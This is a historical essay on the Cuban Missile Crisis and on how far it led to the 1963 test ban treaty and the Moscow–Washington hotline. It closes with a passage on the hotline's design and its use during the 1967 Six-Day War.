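# Arms control after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the breakdown of détente

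## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the years that followed

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. Historians generally regard it as the closest the two states came to nuclear war. In the summer of 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct text link between Washington and Moscow, and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More agreements followed up to 1979, most of them during détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension through talks, trade and agreements. Détente was at its height from about 1969 to 1975. By January 1980 it had broken down, although several of the agreements remained in effect.

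### The crisis

In April 1961, Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Washington continued to plan covert action against him. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a short history by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev secretly agreed with Castro in July 1962 to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter another invasion. According to a University of North Carolina teaching site, the missiles were also meant to narrow the US lead in nuclear weapons. Drawing on Russian military records released in 2022 and published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok concluded that the deployment was a badly thought-out gamble that needed improbable luck.

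On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the launch sites under construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an air strike and then an invasion. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on television on 22 October and called a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. He also demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the bases. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the sites continued, and the US put its nuclear bombers and missiles on DEFCON 2, an alert level that meant war was imminent.

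Kennedy and Khrushchev found a way out of the crisis by exchanging letters. On 26 October, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States declared that it would not invade. He wrote that Soviet "military specialists" would then no longer be needed on the island, but he did not explicitly promise to withdraw the missiles. The next day he publicly added the condition that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally that bordered the Soviet Union.

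Kennedy answered only the letter of 26 October. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he asked that work on the bases stop and that the Soviets make the weapons inoperable under United Nations arrangements. In return he offered a guarantee against invasion. That night his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. He told Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey soon but that this could not be part of a public settlement. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and return them to the Soviet Union.

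The promise about Turkey stayed secret for more than 25 years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, a study by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, uses Kennedy's own tapes to show that he misled three former presidents about the settlement within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. He told Harry Truman that he had rejected the exchange. The US Air Force's leaders also knew nothing of the bargain when the service began dismantling the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy in April 1963 (National Security Archive, 2023). Both Kennedy and Khrushchev had made concessions, but Americans were left with the story that firmness alone had made the Soviet Union back down.

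### Slow messages

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. A messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy's telegram with the translation is marked 7 p.m. (noon in Washington), and the text reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, 11 hours and 32 minutes after the letter was delivered. Writers on the crisis usually say that Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the letter. If the translators had finished by 7 p.m. Moscow time, most of the delay came afterwards, in transmission and delivery.

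Improvised channels were faster but harder to interpret. Also on 26 October, Alexander Feklisov, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, invited the television reporter John Scali to lunch and suggested a deal in which the missiles would leave under United Nations inspection and Kennedy would promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's advisers thought this offer and Khrushchev's letter were parts of the same Soviet move. According to *TWE Remembers*, the Council on Foreign Relations' day-by-day history of the crisis, Feklisov was acting on his own initiative and the match was a coincidence. On 27 October the same advisers spent part of a meeting trying to work out which of two seemingly contradictory messages Khrushchev had written first.

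By the end of the crisis, both leaders were communicating by public broadcast. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance on 28 October, and Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

On 30 October, two days after the crisis ended, the US ambassador in Moscow, Foy Kohler, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962) that he had asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, for a leased teletype wire from the embassy to Paris. Kohler cited the past week as a good example of why he needed one. The matter had been pending for a year and a half. Gromyko called it a question with a beard that was turning grey, and promised only to look into it.

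### Events outside the leaders' control

On Saturday 27 October, while both leaders were looking for a settlement, three encounters between their forces could have started a war. Historians now know a good deal about them, but are more certain about some than others.

A Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructed the episode in Air & Space Forces Magazine from Russian documents and the recollections of Soviet officers. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, had ordered his troops that morning to fire only if the Americans attacked. Anderson then spent more than an hour over Cuba photographing missile sites. Pliev was ill and had gone to rest, so his deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, decided with one other general to fire before the film could reach Washington. Kennedy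 and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not know that a deputy had made the decision against standing orders. In the White House, Kennedy asked whether the attack was a Soviet escalation, and McNamara said it was.

The Soviet defence minister's cable to Pliev the next day fits this account. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK*, his code name, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", since an agreement was emerging. This was a remarkably mild rebuke for disobedience. Plokhy also argues that the loss of control helped push Khrushchev to settle. The timing supports this, and an aide remembered Khrushchev as seriously alarmed, but the American alert had already softened his position, and nobody can say how much the shooting contributed.

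Several thousand miles away, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory. The National Security Archive (2008) published charts and memoranda, found by the journalist Michael Dobbs, that give close timings for the incident. Both countries were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and Captain Charles Maultsby had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples for monitoring the Soviet tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him. Two American fighters carrying nuclear warheads took off from Alaska to bring him home.

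The US Air Force could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air-defence signals, but McNamara did not hear of it until 1:41 p.m. He telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided back and landed in Alaska at 2:25. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The reason the plane went off course is less certain than its route. On the afternoon of the flight, the Pentagon told the White House of apparent gyroscope trouble, but as of 2008 the Air Force had not published its investigation.

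The case of the submarine B-59 is the best known of the three and the hardest to establish. B-59 was one of four Soviet diesel submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, that had sailed for Cuba on 1 October. American destroyers and aircraft hunted it in the western Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal it to surface. Ships' logs confirm the pursuit and that B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October. The only evidence of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did about the torpedo is the submariners' memories, which they kept from the public until 1995.

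Recollections differ on when the danger arose. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) printed the account of Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit on board B-59. Orlov said the submarine was still under water when Savitsky, the captain, ordered the nuclear torpedo assembled and shouted that they would die but sink the enemy. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and a political officer, and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and he called the captain back before anyone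 had passed on the order.

The National Security Archive (2022) treats as confirmed that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but notes that none of the men who said so saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did see it, but *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997) omits both the nuclear torpedo and his own part. He described heat that made men faint, poor contact with Moscow, and news of the crisis that came mainly from American public radio. The instructions he quoted let a captain use conventional weapons without orders if an enemy attacked, so Savitsky's response depended heavily on whether he took gunfire past his boat as an attack. It remains unclear how close he came to firing, and as of 2022 Russia had not released its records of the mission.

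Kennedy did not know about the torpedo, but he wrote to Khrushchev on 28 October that events had been nearing a point where they could have become unmanageable.

### Terms

Arms control means agreements between rival states to limit weapons, their testing or their use. It differs from disarmament, which aims to abolish weapons, and it does not require the two sides to trust or like each other. Confidence-building measures do not limit weapons. They are meant to make a rival's conduct easier to read, for example through advance notice of a missile launch or a fast way to explain a stray aircraft. Such measures bear directly on what went wrong on 27 October, including Maultsby's flight off course, which a ceiling on missile numbers would not have prevented.

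States that agree to arms limits need a way to detect cheating. They can check a rival's compliance from outside its territory with national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors. Anderson had to fly through Cuban airspace to take his photographs, but a satellite can take such photographs from orbit without risking a crew.

Ratification is a state's formal acceptance of a treaty as binding after its representatives have signed it. An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent. Ratification can follow soon after signing, as it did with the test ban treaty, which the three original parties signed on 5 August 1963. They deposited their ratification papers on 10 October, and Khrushchev (1963) wrote to Kennedy that day to mark the event, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The United States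 never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979.

### Timeline, October 1962 to January 1980

- 14 October 1962: A US spy plane photographs Soviet missile sites in Cuba.
- 22 October 1962: Kennedy announces the naval quarantine.
- 28 October 1962: Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles.
- 20 November 1962: The United States ends the quarantine.
- April 1963: The US Air Force removes the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.
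- 20 June 1963: The two governments agree to set up the hotline, which opens on 30 August.
- 5 August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
- October 1964: Soviet leaders remove Khrushchev, and Leonid Brezhnev takes over the Communist Party.
- 27 January 1967: The same three states sign the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.
- June 1967: Washington and Moscow use the hotline during the Six-Day War in the Middle East.
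- 1 July 1968: The three states sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.
- August 1968: Soviet-led forces invade Czechoslovakia, and Washington puts off talks on missiles.
- 17 November 1969: The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki.
- 30 September 1971: The two governments agree to report nuclear accidents and to modernise the hotline.
- 25 May 1972: They sign rules to prevent incidents between their navies at sea.
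- 26 May 1972: President Richard Nixon and Brezhnev sign the SALT I agreements, including the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs).
- 22 June 1973: Nixon and Brezhnev sign the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War.
- October 1973: US forces go on worldwide alert during the Yom Kippur War.
- 3 July 1974: The two leaders sign a treaty that caps the size of underground nuclear tests.
- November 1974: President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settle the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok.
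- January 1975: Moscow rejects a trade agreement after the US Congress ties its benefits to freedom of emigration.
- 1 August 1975: Thirty-five states sign the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights in Europe.
- November 1975: Cuba, a Soviet ally, sends combat troops into the war in Angola.
- 18 June 1979: President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II in Vienna.
- December 1979: Soviet forces invade Afghanistan.
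- 3 January 1980: Carter asks the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II.

The timing of the agreements does not fit well with the idea that the two governments cooperated while they remembered how close they had come to war and returned to rivalry when they forgot. More than three years passed between the test ban and the next arms control treaty, and the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, almost a decade after the crisis. It is therefore an open question whether cooperation faded because fear did, or whether the later agreements and the breakdown had other causes.

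## How far the crisis caused the agreements of 1963

The two governments agreed on the hotline less than eight months after the crisis and signed the test ban treaty a little over nine months after it. What Kennedy and Khrushchev said afterwards supports the view that they had frightened each other into cooperating. But diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, the talks nearly failed in the spring of 1963, and both governments also wanted a treaty for reasons that had little to do with Cuba.

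### From Cuba to Moscow

On 28 October, the day the crisis ended, Kennedy replied to Khrushchev's broadcast by proposing that they give priority to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. He wanted a comprehensive ban, which would include underground tests. Such a ban was difficult to verify because seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore demanded on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors would visit the place where the ground had shaken. Khrushchev regarded such inspectors as spies.

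On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the principle of inspection and offering two or three visits a year. Kennedy said he was encouraged in a reply dated 28 December, which the White House released in January 1963. He added that perhaps only the people responsible for nuclear weapons fully understood what their use would do. But his government wanted eight to ten visits.

This small gap nearly ended the talks because Khrushchev believed the Americans had gone back on their word. He said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that Washington would settle for two to four inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, note that no American record of the conversation exists and that the interpreter supported Dean's denial. The historian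 Lawrence Wittner writes in *Looking Back*, an article on the treaty's origins, that Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three inspections and felt betrayed by Kennedy's higher figure. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, heard the same grievance second-hand. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review* attributes to a Soviet contact named Zhukov the claim that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked".

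Relations then got worse. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. On 3 April he sent Washington a rude letter accusing it of treating the Soviet Union as a second-class power (Wenger and Suri 2000, *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*). Two days later Robert Kennedy described his meeting with Ambassador Dobrynin to the president. In the National Security Archive's record of the White House tape, *April 5, 1963 Conversation*, he recalls that Dobrynin was pleasant. They had first discussed Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who wanted to see Khrushchev.

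Cousins edited the *Saturday Review* and was co-chair of SANE, a leading American group against nuclear testing. He first visited Khrushchev in December 1962. Pope John XXIII had asked him to discuss relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin, and Kennedy had asked him to add that Washington wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours, and Khrushchev's letter on inspections followed five days later. Khrushchev explained the letter by the remark he attributed to Dean, so the timing alone does not show that Cousins prompted it. In April 1963 Cousins went back at Kennedy's urging. After six hours Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding" and said that the next move was Kennedy's, but he did not offer more inspections.

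Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were meanwhile approaching Khrushchev through official channels, as Macmillan had been urging Kennedy to do since late 1961. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains their joint letter of 15 April, which reminded Khrushchev that both had promised in October to renew their efforts on disarmament. The American and British ambassadors then met him together. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported the State Department's statement that they had not discussed numbers. This correspondence led to an agreement to hold high-level talks in Moscow.

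James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban, later called Macmillan its "unsung hero" in an interview for ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats. Goodby had a personal reason to think so, because he had found that Kennedy listened to Macmillan and had passed his own ideas to the president through the British embassy for about three years.

Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington. Cousins had proposed the speech after his April visit, and Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, drew on a draft that Cousins wrote. Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and called for a fresh start on a test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The Soviet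 government broadcast a full translation and allowed the press to print it, according to the JFK Library.

Wittner calls the speech the catalyst for the treaty. Khrushchev had already agreed to receive the envoys, so the speech did not bring about the talks, though it may have helped them go well. Goodby thought the promise on atmospheric tests reassured Khrushchev, after the quarrel over inspections, that he was dealing with someone who could speak for the American government.

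On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such a ban needed no inspections, since the dispute over them was about underground tests. He also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat whom Khrushchev knew, and the British minister Lord Hailsham arrived in Moscow in mid-July with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first. When they met Khrushchev on 15 July, he withdrew all his offers on inspections, which left only the limited ban. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Harriman soon reported Khrushchev was ready to sign it without the non-aggression pact. The negotiators finished the text on 25 July.

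Allen Pietrobon, Cousins's biographer, gives him much of the credit. *Peacemaker in the Cold War* (Pietrobon, 2016) places him among the first practitioners of what diplomats now call Track II diplomacy, in which private citizens try to influence governments. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough* (Pietrobon, 2016) applies the idea to the test ban. Glenn Seaborg, who took part in the American discussions as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his history of the treaty that the April meeting "helped to make history". Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, doubted that the State Department would have proposed the American University speech on its own.

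These are good grounds for crediting Cousins with the speech and with calming Khrushchev at a bad moment, but not for crediting him with the treaty. He went to Khrushchev to rescue a comprehensive test ban by resolving the dispute over inspections, which the two governments never settled.

### The evidence for fear

Kennedy and Khrushchev both spoke of the crisis as a narrow escape. In a New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev and Brezhnev (1962) referred to events "the fatal development of which it was possible to avert" and called for energetic efforts to prevent new crises. Kennedy's remarks to the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 are better evidence of private motives than a public greeting. He said that if the Soviets had had only an hour or two to act, their response would have been spasmodic and might have led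 to nuclear war. Goodby, who saw the negotiations before and after the crisis, thought there was "clearly a lot" in the view that coming close to nuclear war had made Kennedy and Khrushchev want to do something.

The speed of the final talks is weaker evidence of the crisis's influence than it appears. Harriman, Hailsham and Gromyko needed less than two weeks, but Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had already drafted most of the limited treaty in the summer of 1962. The United States and Britain offered it to Moscow on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the U-2 photographed the missile sites, with a comprehensive treaty as the alternative. The Soviets turned both down. By Goodby's account, the text they accepted in July 1963 differed from his draft in only minor ways. The quick result therefore shows that Khrushchev had made up his mind before Harriman arrived, but it doesn't show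 why he had changed it.

Both sides had proposed similar bans before 1962. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it. In November 1961 the Soviets proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests, and the Western governments rejected it. Khrushchev's concession of December 1962 was also largely a return to an old position. Time's *world test ban chronology* lists a Soviet offer of three inspections a year in August 1960, which Moscow withdrew in November 1961. The idea of a hotline also predated the crisis. The American magazine editor Jess Gorkin had campaigned for a direct line since 1960, and the United States included rapid communication between heads of government in its disarmament plan of April 1962.

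Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections may even have delayed the treaty. Goodby recalled that American officials had begun sounding out senators, apparently about the limited ban, and mostly heard no objection. Khrushchev's concession then interrupted them. Both sides argued for the next several months over a comprehensive ban that neither could get, though the draft they eventually signed was already available.

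Earlier confrontations had not helped arms control. In the spring of 1960 negotiators came close to a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests and placed a temporary moratorium on those. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 on 1 May, and the Paris summit, where the leaders might have settled the remaining points, collapsed. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is stronger evidence against the idea that fear produces cooperation. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later judged it more dangerous than the Cuban crisis. Yet during the Berlin crisis Khrushchev ended the test moratorium, and Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks.

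Coming close to war does not reliably lead to an agreement. The Cuban crisis may have been different because Kennedy and Khrushchev ended it with a bargain that each largely carried out. The crisis frightened both men, but it also gave them a recent example of a deal that worked. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and neither man put it quite that way.

### Other reasons for a treaty

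Public anger at nuclear tests began eight years before the crisis. In 1954 fallout from a very large American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. A few months later Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Protest groups such as SANE kept the subject in the newspapers, and public pressure helped bring about the 1958 moratorium on testing. In 1959 scientists found radioactive deposits in wheat and milk in the northern United States.

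The public did not always oppose testing, though. A Gallup poll of July 1961 found Americans in favour of it by two to one. Fear of fallout explains the kind of treaty the governments signed better than it explains the date. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water dealt with most of the contamination that had alarmed people, and Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that it met the demands of world opinion.

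The United States and the Soviet Union also had less to lose militarily by stopping tests than before. They had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Carl Kaysen, a member of the National Security Council staff, told Kennedy that the 1962 series had been moderately useful and was unlikely to alter the strategic balance. In July 1962, McNamara had pointed out that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

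Kennedy's main reason for seeking a test ban, according to Burr and Montford, was to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. On 21 March 1963 he told reporters that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. China worried him most. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a historian in 1964 that Kennedy had been ready to give up a favoured NATO project in return for Soviet help "in taking action, if necessary physically, against China". Burr and Richelson quote the interview, which the government kept classified until 1994, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) also cites a remark by Foster about a bomb being dropped on those facilities by accident, and takes it as a sign that senior officials had considered staging such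 an accident with Moscow.

Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev was interested in joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, would not admit to being worried, and argued that nuclear weapons would make Beijing more restrained. An American plan for joint action therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty.

Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao Zedong can explain more of his interest in the test ban treaty. The two largest communist states were competing to lead their movement, and Mao's envoy Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for bitter talks while Harriman was there. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. Gromyko's wife told Ambassador Kohler at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China tested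 a bomb.

Many historians have argued that Kennedy pursued the treaty partly to drive the Soviet Union and China further apart, but Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, disputes that this was his main purpose. Many documents record Kennedy's concern about a Chinese bomb, and they can be explained without a plan to split Moscow from Beijing.

Moscow feared a nuclear-armed West Germany roughly as much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China. The Soviets worried that Bonn would get nuclear weapons of its own or a share in the multilateral force, a proposed NATO nuclear force at sea that the United States and its European allies would have run together. Kennedy was reportedly willing to trade the project. In February 1963 Rusk told the French ambassador that the Soviets might withhold nuclear help from China if the West withheld it from the Germans.

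Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany, and Wenger and Suri follow him. Khrushchev stopped threatening the Western position in Berlin, and Kennedy confirmed that West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, inside NATO, and under the protection of American troops. In April 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that Berlin was no longer a source of trouble. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, felt that others had been deciding his country's future. He complained bitterly to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him, but he spoke of how the treaty might recognize East Germany and avoided the nuclear question.

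Trachtenberg's account gives reasons, independent of the Cuban crisis, why both governments wanted a treaty. Its weakness is that the German bargain was largely tacit. The treaty's text does not mention it, and historians have to reconstruct it from conversations. The two governments also shared this interest before October 1962. That August, Rusk told Dobrynin that both countries would be better off if none of the states that worried them developed nuclear weapons.

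### Whether, when and in what form

The crisis had the least influence on the form of the treaty. Fallout gave both governments a reason to stop testing in the atmosphere, and they left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on inspections. Both problems already existed in 1959, when Eisenhower first proposed a partial ban.

The near-agreement of 1960 suggests that a treaty was possible without the crisis, though it is impossible to know whether there would have been one. By 1963 the pressure for a treaty had grown, because China was closer to a bomb and both leaders had less control over their allies.

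The crisis best explains the timing of the agreements. Khrushchev refused the limited treaty in August 1962 and accepted nearly the same text eleven months later. In between, he and Kennedy had seen events slip from their control and had begun to spend their own time on arms control, which they had previously left mostly to negotiators. The crisis also influenced Khrushchev indirectly. Mao and Castro attacked him for giving way over Cuba, which deepened the split with China and made a treaty that isolated Beijing more attractive to him. The crisis helps explain why he agreed in 1963, but the choice of July fits more closely with the American University speech and the breakdown of Soviet talks with China.

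The effect of the shared alarm was also limited. On 15 July Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression pact, a freeze on military budgets and a German peace treaty alongside the test ban. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely and kept to the test ban. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asked whether this was a missed opportunity for détente. Students on a college history course, in *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny's "The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty"*, understood him to blame Washington for not pressing Khrushchev towards a fuller ban and for seeing the Cold War in strictly military terms. Khrushchev's proposals support the idea that he wanted a broader easing of tension. It seems less likely that he would have accepted a comprehensive ban, since he withdrew his offer on inspections at the same meeting. A non-aggression pact would have divided NATO, because the State Department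 expected it to imply acceptance of a divided Germany.

The argument that the crisis caused the agreements is stronger for the hotline. Proposals for one before 1962 had failed, and then both leaders spent a week during the crisis waiting for each other's messages. Disputes over China and Germany do not explain why they wanted a faster connection in 1963.

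## The hotline and the duty to report nuclear accidents

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line to 1958, when Gorkin and the economist Thomas Schelling suggested it to American officials. Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone link to Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Kennedy did not raise it. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft in June 1962, two months after the American proposal, but the talks stalled. The United States tried again in December, and this time the talks succeeded. The White House (1963) called the result "a limited but practical step forward".

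### How the link worked

Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the American and Soviet delegates to the Geneva disarmament conference, signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963. Its opening words, quoted from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *USSR and United States of America* (1970), reserved the link "for use in time of emergency", but the two governments did not define an emergency. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, each government had to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

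The main circuit was a telegraph cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Both ends could transmit at the same time. A radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, carried technical messages and served as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

The hotline carried only text, although films show it as a red telephone. Its designers feared that a spoken conversation would lead to hasty decisions, outbursts of emotion and mistranslation. They chose teleprinters, machines that type out text sent over a wire, to give leaders time to think. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, so each capital needed machines for both alphabets. The Americans sent four sets of teleprinters to Moscow in July 1963, and the Soviets sent four Cyrillic sets to Washington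 in August. A press caption from that August, reproduced by the Crypto Museum, said that messages would travel in both languages to prevent errors. In 1967, however, American staff had to translate the Soviet messages themselves.

The two governments encrypted the messages with a one-time pad, a secret key of random characters as long as the message. The teleprinters represented each character as five binary digits. The encryption machine compared each digit of the message with the matching digit of the key, and sent 0 if they were the same and 1 if they differed. If a character was 10110 and the key was 01100, the machine sent 11010. The machine at the other end applied the same key to 11010 and recovered 10110. Nobody can break this cipher if the key is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. Each country delivered the key tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the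 other's capital. The method was public knowledge, so neither side had to show the other the more sensitive ciphers it used elsewhere.

The link opened on 30 August 1963 with an American test message about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, which used every letter of the English alphabet. A Soviet diplomat later asked the secretary of state what it meant. Operators kept testing the line every hour, the Americans in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. American staff avoided *Winnie the Pooh* in case the Soviets took a story about a foolish bear as an insult to Russia.

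The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records the timing of one hotline exchange. At 8:48 a.m. Washington time on 10 June 1967, Soviet operators transmitted a message from Premier Aleksei Kosygin to President Lyndon Johnson. The Pentagon terminal logged it at 8:52. A translator had produced a quick English version by 9:00, and Johnson had it at 9:05. He approved a reply at 9:30, and operators sent it at 9:39. Kosygin's message reached Johnson in 17 minutes, whereas Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 had taken more than eleven hours to reach the White House.

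Transmission times survive for seven of the nine messages that Kosygin sent Johnson that week. Those seven took between 8 and 43 minutes to reach him. The slowest left Moscow at 9:48 a.m. on 8 June and reached Johnson at 10:31. To reply quickly, he had to rely on a rough translation, because the official one was not ready until 12:35.

### The first real use

Accounts disagree on when the two governments first made serious use of the hotline. Some lists begin with Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The Liberty Incident, a researcher's website about an episode in the 1967 war, says the link carried only annual New Year greetings before that war. The State Department calls Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one. Earlier traffic may well have included greetings or condolences, but no declassified record shows the leaders using the link in a crisis before that day.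 Kosygin began the exchange, although popular accounts often credit Johnson.

The number of messages has also caused confusion. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on Lbj During Six-day War* (1968) repeated the magazine's claim that the leaders used the link five times during the war. The declassified record contains 20 messages. Simon and Simon count 19 between Kosygin and Johnson, and one repeating a telegram from Rusk to Gromyko.

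### The Six-Day War

In May 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June, and the fighting spread to Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, while the United States was close to Israel, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would intervene. Yet neither used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, relying instead on letters and embassies.

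Kosygin's first message urged the United States to use its influence to restrain Israel. The Soviet operators wanted to know that Johnson was physically at the American end before they began. This probably explains why, according to notes published with *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*, McNamara telephoned Johnson at 7:57, two minutes before the message's logged arrival.

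In Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that Johnson's reply was mistakenly addressed to "Comrade Kosygin" after the American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address him. The Russians wondered whether Johnson was mocking them, but Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, guessed what had happened. The text on file begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so the operators probably added the other greeting themselves.

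Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted the first message before the war, perhaps to gain time for their allies. Kosygin had inspected the equipment beforehand and said he might soon need it. His message was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had also joined the fighting by then. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon allow that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread.

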